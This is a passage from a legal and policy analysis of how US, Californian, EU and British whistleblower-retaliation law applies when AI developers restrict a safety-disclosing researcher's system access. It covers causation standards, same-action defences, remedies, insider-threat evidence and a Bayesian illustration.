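Paid leave is a harder case because the employee loses no wages, and US courts have divided on it. A few days at home on full pay while someone reads the logs does most people little harm. If the law treated every such leave as harmful, companies might do nothing about real risks or go straight to dismissal. But the *Burlington* test concerns what would deter people from complaining, and money is only part of that. Lemoine's paid leave at Google began with the loss of his account and ended in dismissal, and the salary would do little to reassure a colleague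 who expected the same treatment.

A safety researcher on leave with her account locked also can't read the records that would show whether her warning was right. Her leave probably counts as harm if it lasts for weeks, even on full pay.

#### Different wording in different laws

*Burlington* rested partly on the wording of Title VII. Its ban on discrimination refers to pay and the terms of employment, but its ban on retaliation does not. The judges concluded that retaliation can be unlawful even when it is unconnected with the job. One of their examples was the FBI's refusal, against its own policy, to investigate death threats against an agent and his wife. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, repeats the point in a comment on jury instructions, *Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” Defined*.

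Sarbanes-Oxley has narrower wording. It forbids an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass" or otherwise discriminate against an employee in "the terms and conditions of employment". S. 1792, the pending federal bill on AI whistleblowers, has similar language. A company could argue that access to a computer system is not a term of employment. That argument might succeed for a chat channel the employee read out of curiosity, but it is weak if the company hired the employee to test a model and then blocked access to it. An account lock also looks much like a suspension.

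Article 19 of the EU Whistleblower Directive prohibits retaliation, and British law protects workers from "detriment". The ordinary meaning of "detriment" would cover losing a permission that someone needs for her work.

#### The test applied to access

The table applies the *Burlington* test to the restrictions a company might choose. These are predictions, not rulings.

| Restriction | Serious enough? | What could change the answer |
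|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Probably not | Managers tell her colleagues that security is watching her |
| Block on downloads | Usually not | Her experiments require moving files to another machine |
| Approval by a second employee | Uncertain | The second employee is the manager she reported |
| Loss of the weights | Yes, if she works with them | She has not opened them for a year |
| Removal from a project | Usually | The project was ending for everyone |
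| Account lock with pay | Yes, after more than a few days | The company lifts it the next day and tells nobody |

A company should also consider its restrictions together. Five small ones in a fortnight may deter people as effectively as a suspension.

The discloser's circumstances also matter, because the judges said to take the view of a reasonable person in her position. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe how such an employee risks her right to stay in the country along with her job. Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, proposes amendments to S. 1792. An employee on a visa might reasonably take the loss of one permission as a sign that dismissal is coming, so a restriction that would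 only annoy a citizen could silence her.

### Whether the disclosure helped to cause the restriction

Sarbanes-Oxley and several other federal whistleblower laws split the burden of proving causation between the employee and the employer. The employee must show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision even if other factors mattered more. The employer can then raise the same-action defence by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure.

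The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote market research at UBS, and regulations required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that two heads of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his work. The supervisor had given him a very strong review a couple of months earlier, but now told him to write what the business wanted. The supervisor then recommended that UBS remove Murray or transfer him to the trading desk, which did not want him. UBS fired Murray that February. At trial, UBS attributed the firing to bad markets and a $2 billion trading loss, and argued that there was no evidence that the supervisor bore Murray ill will.

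The Supreme Court held unanimously that Murray did not have to prove ill will. An employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected disclosure, even if it means well. The judges gave the example of an employer who believes an employee would be happier in a job without regulatory reporting duties. Similarly, if a researcher complains about the incident log and her manager takes her off it to spare her stress, his good intentions are not a defence. Another federal appeals court had already held in *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014) that employees do not have to prove retaliatory intent.

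The employee still has to show that someone made a choice and that the disclosure was one of the reasons for it. Justice Samuel Alito stressed this in a separate opinion, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined. If software locks every account that copies more than a certain number of files, and one of those accounts belongs to an employee who wrote a letter to the board, it is hard to see how the letter contributed to the lock. The employer also has to have known about the disclosure. But if someone who knows about it later decides to keep the account locked, the employee can challenge that decision separately.

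#### How small a part is enough

The trial judge in Murray's case told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. UBS successfully challenged this definition when the case returned to the appeals court. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the disclosure must actually have caused or helped to cause the decision. The judges gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. Her disclosure affected the dismissal process but was not necessarily a reason for the dismissal. One of the three judges dissented.

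Murray asked the Supreme Court to intervene again, arguing in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts had adopted the broader definition. The court refused to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The refusal did not settle which definition is right, so a company may face a different test in New York than in most of the country.

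The difference matters when a disclosure changes how carefully a company acts. Suppose security wants to lock an account on Monday but waits until Thursday because the legal department insists on reviewing any measure against a whistleblower. Under the New York definition, the disclosure did not contribute to the lock and, if anything, delayed it. Under the broader definition, a jury could find that the disclosure affected the decision in some way. The company would then have to prove its same-action defence, which it could probably do, but only after a more expensive trial. This small disadvantage of legal review is not a good reason to skip it.

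The jury in Murray v. UBS asked the judge whether "UBS" included people who had contributed passively, such as by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge answered that the jurors should consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's disclosure had affected the decision because of that disclosure. At an AI lab, a manager might usually call security to vouch for his researchers when an alert goes off. If he doesn't call for the researcher who reported him, his silence may have helped cause the access restriction, even though he didn't order or sign it.

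#### What the employee has to work with

A discloser rarely has a document in which the employer admits its motive. Murray relied largely on the short time between his reports and his dismissal, and on the good review he received before he made the reports. An employee who has lost access to her account may not even have her own emails. The Supreme Court acknowledged that employers hold most of the evidence and said that shifting the burden of proof to them makes them answer the employee's circumstantial case.

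Under the contributing-factor rule, an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason is false. According to Sayidali and colleagues, almost nobody can prove that OpenAI was retaliating when it dismissed the safety executive who had objected to a product launch. If a law with this rule protected her objections, she would not need to refute the company's accusation that she had discriminated. She could shift the burden of proof by showing that her objections also played a part in her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination alone.

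California goes further for some claims. Gitau and colleagues report that SB 497 presumes retaliation when an employer takes an adverse action within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer shows otherwise. California's protections are spread across several sections of its Labor Code, so a discloser's lawyer has to check that the presumption applies to the section the claim relies on. The paper proposes the same presumption for S. 1792, so that an employee would not have to connect the decision to her disclosure when the two were close together in time.

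Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive reverses the burden of proof. Gitau and colleagues describe this kind of rule as international best practice because the burden shifts before the employee has offered any evidence that her report contributed to the employer's action. A company that locks a Paris researcher's account should therefore expect to have to justify the restriction from the outset.

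### Proving that the company would have done the same

The clear-and-convincing standard requires much more certainty than the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, though courts do not express it as a percentage. For example, if a jury thinks it 65% likely that a company would have locked the account anyway, the company would win under the ordinary standard but would probably lose under the clear-and-convincing one. LCW, a law firm, notes that California's Labor Code sets the same standard for employers in claims under section 1102.5.

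The Supreme Court's test for applying the defence is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Here, the question is whether the company would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if she had made no disclosure. The company has to show that it would have done so, not just that it was entitled to. A policy that allows security to lock any account after a large download is therefore of little help to the company if security almost never does so.

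The company also has to show that it would have taken the *same* action. If it normally responds to a suspicious download by blocking further downloads for two days, that practice can justify a two-day block but not a five-week lock on the whole account. A good reason for a restriction may also stop applying while the restriction is still in place. If investigators clear the researcher after a week, the company would have to show that it keeps other people locked out after clearing them, which is unlikely.

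An employer can lose this defence by telling an employee that it would have acted differently without the disclosure. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning, instead of being dismissed, if not for his security memo. OpenAI disputes his account. If a law protected the memo and a court believed him, OpenAI could not credibly claim that it would have dismissed him anyway.

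#### When the disclosure itself reveals a breach

A disclosure may contain information that would worry the company whoever it came from. Suppose the researcher's letter to the board mentions that she has emailed the incident log to her private account. The company learned of the email only from her disclosure, so the defence might seem impossible.

The Supreme Court cited a 1995 ruling, *Watson v. Department of Justice*, in which judges considered whether the employer would have acted if it had learned the contents of the disclosure in another way. A company that locks the account of anyone it finds sending incident records to private email can therefore do the same to an employee who sent them as part of a safety disclosure. The Supreme Court treated a hypothetical from UBS, the employer in the case before it, in the same way. If an employee's disclosure drives away a client and leaves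 him with no work to do, the question is whether the company would have dismissed him had the client left for another reason.

Under this reasoning, the company can respond to an act that her letter happened to reveal, but not to the letter itself. It can't justify the restriction by claiming that it would restrict anyone who accused management of hiding incidents, because that argument would leave every discloser unprotected.

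### A report, an alert and a locked account

Suppose the researcher sends her legally protected letter to the board on day 0. On day 6, monitoring software flags her account for downloading 4,000 files from the incident log in one evening. On day 7, security locks the account, and it stays locked for five weeks while investigators find out what she did with the files. Five weeks is long enough to count as harm, so the case depends on whether the letter caused the lockout.

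In the first scenario, the company has behaved well and would very probably win. The software applies one threshold to everybody, and the analyst who locks the account has never heard of the letter. During the past year, the same alert went off for 20 other people, security locked 19 of their accounts, and similar investigations took four to six weeks. The researcher can point out that the lock came only seven days after her letter, which is suspicious. But if nobody involved in the decision knew of the letter, she will struggle to show that it contributed. California's presumption, if it applies, gives her an advantage, but the company should still be able to overcome it with its records.

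**An earlier alert.** Now suppose that the same alert had gone off three weeks before the letter, after a similar download, and that security had asked her what she was doing, accepted her answer and left her account alone. The main difference between the two incidents is the letter, so the company is now likely to lose. This is close to the comparison that the Supreme Court described, except that it compares her with her earlier self. The company might still win if the second download contained much more sensitive files, or if it had tightened the rule for everyone between the two downloads.

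An earlier alert can also help the company if security responded by opening a case and scheduling the access lock before the disclosure letter arrived. Dated records would then show that the decision came first, so the disclosure could not have caused the restriction unless managers knew the letter was coming.

Suppose that a colleague on the same team downloaded about as many files in the same month, and that security only telephoned him instead of restricting his access. The company could still win if it can explain the difference, for example by showing that he warned security beforehand or that his files described incidents the company had already published. Without an explanation, this one close match may hurt the company's case more than the 19 less similar employees help it, because the company needs clear and convincing evidence. A jury may doubt that the treatment of those 19 shows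 much about how security treats safety researchers, since some of them are sales staff with no reason to open the log.

**The company's explanation may change.** The notice on day 7 mentions the download. A month later, her manager says that the company has lost trust in her, and in court its lawyers say that her project no longer required the log. Each statement could be true, but if nobody had the later reasons in mind on day 7, they do not show what the company would have done then. The remark about trust hurts the company's case more, since a jury may conclude that her manager lost trust in her because of the letter. OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang would raise a similar difficulty if they sued under such a law, because they say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and the public a broader one. Giving different people different reasons is less suspicious, though,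 than changing the explanation for one person's treatment.

**An inquiry opened because of the report.** Suppose a manager, angry about an employee's letter to the board, asks security on day 1 to look closely at her account. An analyst lowers the alert threshold for her alone, and on day 6 the software flags a download that would not have triggered an alert for anyone else. She did download the files, and the company may sincerely regard that as a serious breach. But if she had not written to the board, she would have kept her access, because nobody would have looked. The company would probably lose unless it could show that it would have found the download anyway, for instance in a monthly review of all large transfers. The *Watson* ruling does not obviously help the company, since the letter did not mention the download and the company went looking for misconduct.

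The result is less clear if the company opened the log to check her allegations and found the download by accident. The letter led to the discovery, but the board ought to investigate complaints. The company's best argument is that it would have locked the account of anyone whose download it found while reviewing the log. A written record that the review covered the allegations, and not her, would support this argument.

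### What a court can order

An employee bringing a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley starts at the Department of Labor and can then go to federal court, as she would under S. 1792. She can win reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses. These remedies suit someone who has lost her job better than a researcher who has lost access but still receives full pay.

Murray's case also shows how long a remedy can take. The trial court awarded him $903,300, plus nearly twice that amount in lawyers' fees and costs. In February 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired him, the Second Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back. A researcher who waited even two years to regain access to a model might find that the company had replaced it, and that the harm she warned about had already occurred or was no longer a risk.

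#### Money and penalties

AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. S. 1792 would award double back pay but does not mention shares, and there is little case law on shares that an employee has not yet fully earned. In *Shah v. Skillz*, which they cite, the court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to explicitly include equity in back pay.

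They argue that a remedy covering only 20 to 30% of an employee's real loss is inadequate. On their own figures for annual pay, though, doubling the cash part alone would give an Anthropic engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each lost year, close to her full pay. The larger problem is probably that when she leaves, she forfeits shares that have risen in value since the company granted them. The prospect of losing them can deter an employee from complaining long before anyone dismisses her. If she sees a locked account as the first step towards dismissal, she may stop complaining to protect her shares.

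The paper also proposes fines of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations. A company with $50 billion in revenue could then be fined up to $500 million for unlawfully locking one account. A fine that large would be a deterrent, whereas a $600,000 payout, according to the paper, matters little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

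Their most severe proposal would make deliberate retaliation a crime. Anyone who broke the law knowingly, willfully and with intent to retaliate could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. This would apply to individual managers and staff who authorised the retaliation or knowingly took part. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which Murray did not have to do, so an honest security officer should have little to fear. But the threat of prison might still make him hesitate when a security alert involves a whistleblower, and if the theft were real, the company could lose the weights. Congress could reduce that danger by stating expressly that a brief restriction made in good faith on evidence of theft is not a crime.

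Several of the other amendments would widen the bill's coverage:

- It would protect reports of a danger whether or not the company had failed to respond appropriately, which removes a condition that the authors consider unprecedented in federal whistleblower law.
- It would protect reports that a company had broken a state law on AI.
- Anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement would qualify, including outside evaluators and their organisations.
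- Helping another person to make a disclosure, or refusing an order that one reasonably believes to be unlawful, would be protected too.
- Withdrawing visa sponsorship because of a disclosure would count as retaliation, and the employee could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint was pending.
- Employers could not use confidentiality agreements or other means to discourage protected disclosures in advance.
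- Public disclosure would be protected if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, though not for classified information.

The amendment on evaluators would let them sue a developer that punishes them by cutting off their access to the model. This is the most obvious way for a developer to punish them, because it can't dismiss someone else's employees.

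#### Orders before the case is over

A court can sometimes order an employer to stop an action before deciding the case. In *Burlington*, the Supreme Court saw no reason why a judge could not have issued an injunction against a retaliatory suspension, even if the employer later repaid the wages. For a researcher who needs her access now, such an order could be worth more than any later payment.

In their July 2026 paper, Gitau and colleagues propose adding interim orders to S. 1792. They would adopt wording from section 98.7 of California's Labor Code, which lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction after finding reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law. They also cite a federal precedent in the Mine Act, for workers who raise health and safety concerns. Reasonable cause is much easier to show than a violation, so an employee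 could keep her position while the case continued. But under the California wording, the official asks for the order, and a busy agency may take weeks to decide whether to ask. Congress would do better to let the employee apply as well.

The proposal refers to employees keeping their position, but doesn't settle whether they also keep their access. A judge would have good reasons to hesitate before ordering a company to restore an employee's access to weights or incident logs when it suspects that employee of leaking. If the employee then copied the weights, no later ruling could retrieve them. The judge may not understand the systems well enough to know which permissions are safe to restore, and the company may be reluctant to explain its weaknesses in a court file. Permissions at a lab also change every week, so an order to restore all the access the employee had on a certain date could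 soon become impossible to supervise.

These difficulties are a reason for a judge to issue narrower orders rather than deny the researcher help. The judge could order the company to keep her in her position with the same salary and shares, and to preserve every record she cited. The judge could also let her read the relevant log entries on a company machine with exports disabled and a neutral observer present. If even that seemed too risky, an independent expert could read them and report to the court. She would not get all of her old work back, but the company could no longer use the access restriction to keep the evidence from everyone who might act on it. A company that objected even to supervised reading would have to explain what security risk remained.

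## Establishing a security reason that does not depend on the disclosure

A company that restricts a discloser's access needs a reason that would hold if she had never complained. The same-action defence requires one in court. It is also a sensible test for security staff, who may have to act before a lawyer has decided whether the law protects the disclosure. One way to apply it is to read the security file without the sentences about the complaint. Thousands of files moving to a private drive would give the company grounds to act, but her ability to open the model weights is not a reason to restrict her in particular, since everyone else on her project can open them too.

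### What developers are protecting

AI developers worry mainly about people stealing their weights and designs, spying on their plans and sabotaging their models. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised all three concerns in an October 2026 letter to the defence secretary. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he said a malicious insider could steal weights, reveal how the armed forces use a model, or insert a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. A backdoor may be the hardest of these to notice, because the model appears to work normally. Banks did not identify a new incident at any company that supplies the Pentagon.

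The best-established case is the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, an employee whom prosecutors accused of taking the secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026, and he took thousands of pages, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a separate case, which has so far produced only charges, against three engineers accused of moving confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. Both prosecutions concern where files went, which a company can check without knowing what an employee thinks of the company.

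Defences against capable insiders seem weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale that RAND, a US research institute, developed for protecting weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic reportedly wrote in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards and that no frontier developer does better.

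A company in that position has good reason to reduce the number of people who can reach its weights. That reason applies equally to everyone with access, and it doesn't get stronger when one of them writes to the board. With weak defences, a clean log is also little evidence that nothing was stolen, since a skilled thief may not set off an alert.

Outsiders can also compromise an employee's account. Reuters reports that the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached some of the company's internal systems. An alert on a discloser's account may therefore mean that someone has stolen her login. The company should lock the account at once, as it would for any employee, but treat her as the likely victim and give her a new login once it has checked her devices.

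If a company lets hundreds of engineers read nearly everything, it can't sensibly call one of them suspicious for having read widely. OpenAI, for example, kept most of its code in a single repository, so staff with access to it could see many projects. The company says it holds its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

A lab can close a repository to everyone who doesn't need it. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, describes OpenAI doing something similar in 2025, when it reduced the number of people who could see sensitive projects and blocked unapproved outside connections. A discloser who loses access in such a change has little reason to complain, provided the company set the criteria without her in mind.

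### The recording device at OpenAI

The evidence in OpenAI's best-known insider case was unrelated to anyone's views on safety. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use the room or attend meetings there.

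Investigators later found a similar device in the engineer's bag, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The FBI also alleges that he used an AI agent to look up meeting-room calendars for about a month, until mid-September. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, but he has not stood trial. His lawyer points out in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. On 19 October a judge ordered him to stay in custody until trial because of concerns about his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending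 Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. His lawyers dispute that he is a flight risk.

If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI had an independent security reason as soon as it connected him with the device. The footage and the second device would be equally strong evidence if he had written to the board about safety a week earlier. The messages about a job are much weaker evidence by themselves, and they matter here because of the hidden recorder. Many honest engineers talk to recruiters in their home countries, and a company that restricted all of them would lose a good part of its staff.

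Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted his access to systems and offices in stages, suspended it completely, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation. A company may therefore leave a suspect with some access to avoid alerting him, even if it considers him dangerous. So even if the three safety researchers kept their full access during the week between OpenAI's inspection of their phones and their dismissal, OpenAI may still have feared another leak. But the wish to avoid alerting them is a less convincing explanation in their case, because they already knew they were under investigation.

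### Evidence about conduct and evidence about attitude

A security team can usually justify a restriction only by an employee's conduct, meaning what she did with systems or information. Her opinion of the company, her feelings about working there and who she associates with are usually not enough, because far too many honest people share the attitudes that might worry a security team. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter calling for slower development, and security teams that treated criticism as a warning sign would have had to monitor all of them.

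| Evidence | Possible innocent explanation | What would turn it into a security reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying | A backup, a board paper or an incident investigation | The files have no connection with her work or complaint, or they went to a private device |
| Use of another person's credentials | A colleague asked her to finish a job | She reached systems closed to her, or tried to hide who was using them |
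| Secrets sent outside | The company had approved the recipient | Nobody had approved it, and the recipient had no legal right to the material |
| Disabled logging | A software fault or an authorised test | She disabled it herself shortly before opening sensitive files |
| Criticism of the company | She means it | Nothing, unless the criticism itself reveals secrets |
| Discontent | Pay, workload or a bad manager | Nothing by itself |
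| Contact with safety groups | Her job requires it | She passed them secrets without permission |

Conduct still needs interpretation, as Mitchell's copying at Google showed. Using a colleague's password is more serious than it may look, because the log then records the wrong person and nobody can reconstruct what happened. It differs from using a permission that the company granted and forgot to withdraw, as Wang says happened with the executive's email at OpenAI, though she may still have misused that permission.

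Contact with outsiders is the easiest evidence to misread. Mint reports that OpenAI has warned staff about strangers who might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one training scenario, a spy befriends an employee at a playground, where both have brought a child. The employee has done nothing wrong and may be the first to notice that the spy's questions are odd. If the contact counted against her, she would have a good reason not to report it.

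Likewise, when a researcher meets a safety organisation, the company needs to know what she told the organisation. At Anthropic, staff are supposed to talk to METR's embedded team about most of their work, so frequent meetings could simply be part of her job. If the rules are unclear, the company can ask her to stop until it has clarified them. This protects its secrets without assuming that she has disclosed any.

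Nationality raises a similar difficulty. Some US officials consider it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals, while Mint notes that much of the world's leading AI talent comes from China. Even if spies disproportionately came from one country, nearly all employees from that country would still be honest. A researcher's nationality and her safety complaint, even taken together, are not evidence that she breached security.

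An explicit threat is an exception. If a researcher writes that she will publish the weights on Friday unless the company delays a release, she is saying what she plans to do, and security can act before then. Security shouldn't apply this exception to someone who writes that the public deserves to know, since people at AI companies often write that.

A team may also notice that someone is unhappy and want to respond. Her manager can talk to her or fix the problem without searching her account more closely. Research on organisational support suggests that such support might even reduce the risk.

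### What S. 5601 would require

Congress is considering rules that would make developers explain their insider-threat measures to the government. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill covers companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write regulations under which these companies would:

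- describe how they vet staff, limit insider threats, control access and prevent theft of or tampering with weights;
- report known or suspected material incidents such as espionage, unauthorised access, theft or sabotage;
- submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days;
- notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that presents an acute national security risk.

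The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed similar guidance in the House.

These reports could help an honest discloser. A company that has told the Pentagon in writing how it controls access would find it harder to invent a stricter rule for one researcher. If the company has described a procedure for suspicious downloads, the researcher's lawyer can ask whether it followed that procedure.

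But the deadlines could also work against an employee. Suppose a security officer learns that a researcher has copied 30 pages of an incident log, and he doesn't yet know whether she is preparing a letter to the board or planning to sell them. If he waits and she was planning to sell them, the company may have missed a deadline under a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If he reports her as a suspected insider threat, he protects the company, but the Defense Department then has a file on her. After that, managers may find it awkward to restore her access even if she has a good explanation.

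The bill's sponsors could reduce this danger by stating that neither a safety disclosure nor contact with a regulator is an incident in itself. The guidance could include the same statement, along with instructions for reporting a suspicious transfer without naming the employee until someone has heard her side. Banks told reporters that he wants the Pentagon to have the visibility to stop insider threats, but a report that treated critics as suspects would make those threats harder to detect.

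### How much a disclosure changes the odds

Even if people planning theft were more likely than others to complain, a complaint would be very weak evidence that a particular person was planning theft. Some invented numbers show why.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people with privileged access is planning a theft, and that these planners are three times as likely as everyone else to make a safety disclosure. Among 100,000 people with access, 100 are planning a theft and 99,900 are not. If 1% of the 99,900 make a disclosure, that is 999 people. The rate among the planners is then 3%, which adds 3 more. So 3 of the 1,002 people who make a disclosure are planning a theft, or about 0.3%.

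The general formula is Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability:

**P = (r × b) / (r × b + 1 − b)**

Here *b* is the share of all privileged users who plan theft, and *r* is the rate of the evidence among those users divided by its rate among the rest. If *b* is 0.001 and *r* is 3, P is 0.003 divided by 1.002, or 0.3% again.

A policy of restricting every discloser would therefore restrict 999 honest people to stop three thieves. The other 97 thieves, who did not write to the board, would keep their access.

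Now suppose that security software raises an alert 100 times as often for planners as for other people. If the company knows nothing else about someone who triggers it, P is 0.1 divided by 1.099, or about 9%. That is thirty times the figure for a discloser, but roughly ten of every eleven people who trigger the alert are honest.

The results depend heavily on the share of planners, which nobody knows. Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm that sells security assessments, told Mint that catching one spy means "there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number, and his firm could benefit if clients believed it. In the table, the two ratios stay the same and only the share of planners changes.

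| Share of privileged users planning theft | Chance that a discloser is one | Chance that someone who triggers the alert is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

#### When a discloser triggers an alert

If someone has made a disclosure and also triggered the alert, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the company can multiply their ratios, which gives an *r* of 300 and a probability of about 23%. On these assumptions, a company that ignored the disclosure would discard useful information.

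The assumption of independence is probably wrong. People who report a danger often collect records to support what they say, so honest disclosers will trigger download alerts more often than honest colleagues who have nothing to report. Suppose they trigger them ten times as often, while planners trigger them at the same rate whether or not they complain. Among disclosers, the alert is then only 10 times as common for planners as for honest people. The combined *r* falls to 30 and the probability to about 3%, a third of the figure for the alert alone. Knowing about the disclosure should then make the company less worried, because the employee may have downloaded the records to support it.

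The ratio of three may be wrong too. A careful thief avoids attention, and writing to the board attracts it. If people planning a theft were only a third as likely as others to make a disclosure, a disclosure would lower the chance that someone was planning one from 0.1% to about 0.03%. The company has no data to show which ratio is right, so it has no good statistical reason to count a disclosure against anyone, and it also has legal reasons not to.

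#### What the numbers leave out

The example covers only planned theft. It leaves out carelessness, which is probably more common, and sabotage, which may produce no unusual download. It does not distinguish among people with privileged access, although someone who can export weights can do far more harm than someone who can read a chat channel. It also assumes that an alert has a fixed meaning. In practice, security staff learn more within hours by looking at which files moved and where they went. Finding that a file went to a competitor's address can raise the probability of theft from 9% to near certainty, and finding that the download was a backup job scheduled by the IT department can reduce it almost to zero.

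How likely a theft must be before the company acts depends on how severe the action is. A 9% chance that someone is about to take the weights may well justify blocking her exports for a day while an analyst looks at the files, but it would be a terrible reason to dismiss her. If the chance is 0.3%, before anyone has looked at what she did, even the one-day block is hard to defend unless the company is prepared to impose it on everyone with the same access.

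### Documents copied as proof

Some staff copy documents to support their disclosures, so the conduct that raises a security concern overlaps with the disclosure. Removing the complaint from the security file may then remove the only explanation for the copying.

Whether the copying was lawful is a separate question from whether it creates a security risk. Its lawfulness depends on the jurisdiction, and a company needs legal advice before it accuses anyone of theft or misconduct. Legal protection for a report doesn't automatically excuse everything someone did to obtain the evidence. S. 1792, for instance, would protect only a "lawful act". But a confidentiality agreement doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour. SB 53 limits such agreements, so if a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, the company probably can't call the report a breach merely because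 her contract describes the incident log as secret.

Suppose a researcher's letter to the board cites three incidents. The relevant facts for the security team are what she copied, how closely it matches her complaint, where the copies are now and who can open them.

In the mildest version, she exports the 12 log entries on those incidents and attaches them to the letter on the company's system. Nothing has left the company, and the board is entitled to read both the letter and the entries. The company has no security reason to restrict her, even if a policy technically required permission to export.

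She might instead have sent the 12 entries to her private email because she feared that someone would alter the log. Her copies are still a real risk, since the company doesn't control that account and a hacker might get into it. But the risk is limited to those 12 entries, and the company can secure them. It should first preserve the original records and give a copy to someone independent of the managers she accused. Until it does, she has a fair reason to keep her own copies. If she refuses to give them up after that, the company has better grounds for concern.

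If she copied all 4,000 files in the log to a private drive, the complaint explains only a small part of what she did. She may still be honest. Perhaps she was frightened and had no time to choose, or thought the pattern across many incidents was the real evidence. But a company would worry about anyone who had 4,000 incident records on a private drive, so it can restrict further exports while it finds out why she copied them. Her explanation should help determine how long the restriction lasts.

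Model weights could be relevant evidence, for example if an employee says that a model behaves dangerously and managers deny it. But an investigator can test the model on the company's machines, so the employee doesn't need to take the weights home to prove her point. If she takes them anyway, the company can treat her as it would anyone else who did.

The recipient also affects the risk. A regulator can usually keep documents confidential, and a lawyer has a professional duty to do so. A newspaper has no such duty, and a competitor would use the documents. If a company restricts someone for sending 12 entries to a regulator, it can't easily claim it feared a competitor would get them. It may still ask the regulator to handle them securely.

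The timing of copying can help a company distinguish evidence gathering from theft. Copying that begins shortly before a complaint and stops once the complaint is complete is consistent with gathering evidence. If an employee keeps copying for weeks after the board has preserved the log, she needs another explanation. The company should still be careful, because an honest discloser may keep finding new incidents at work, and finding them may be her job.

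### Personal phones

A company can usually learn a good deal about a suspected leak from its own systems, which record who opened a file, who exported it and which company device sent it. A personal phone contains much more than the company needs to know, and a discloser's phone may hold messages to her lawyer, a regulator or a member of Congress.

Those messages are a danger to the company as well as to her. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee whose employer believes she may disclose a violation to an authority. If an investigator reads on her phone that she plans to call the attorney general, the company will have that belief, and it will have to show that any later restriction had nothing to do with what the investigator read.

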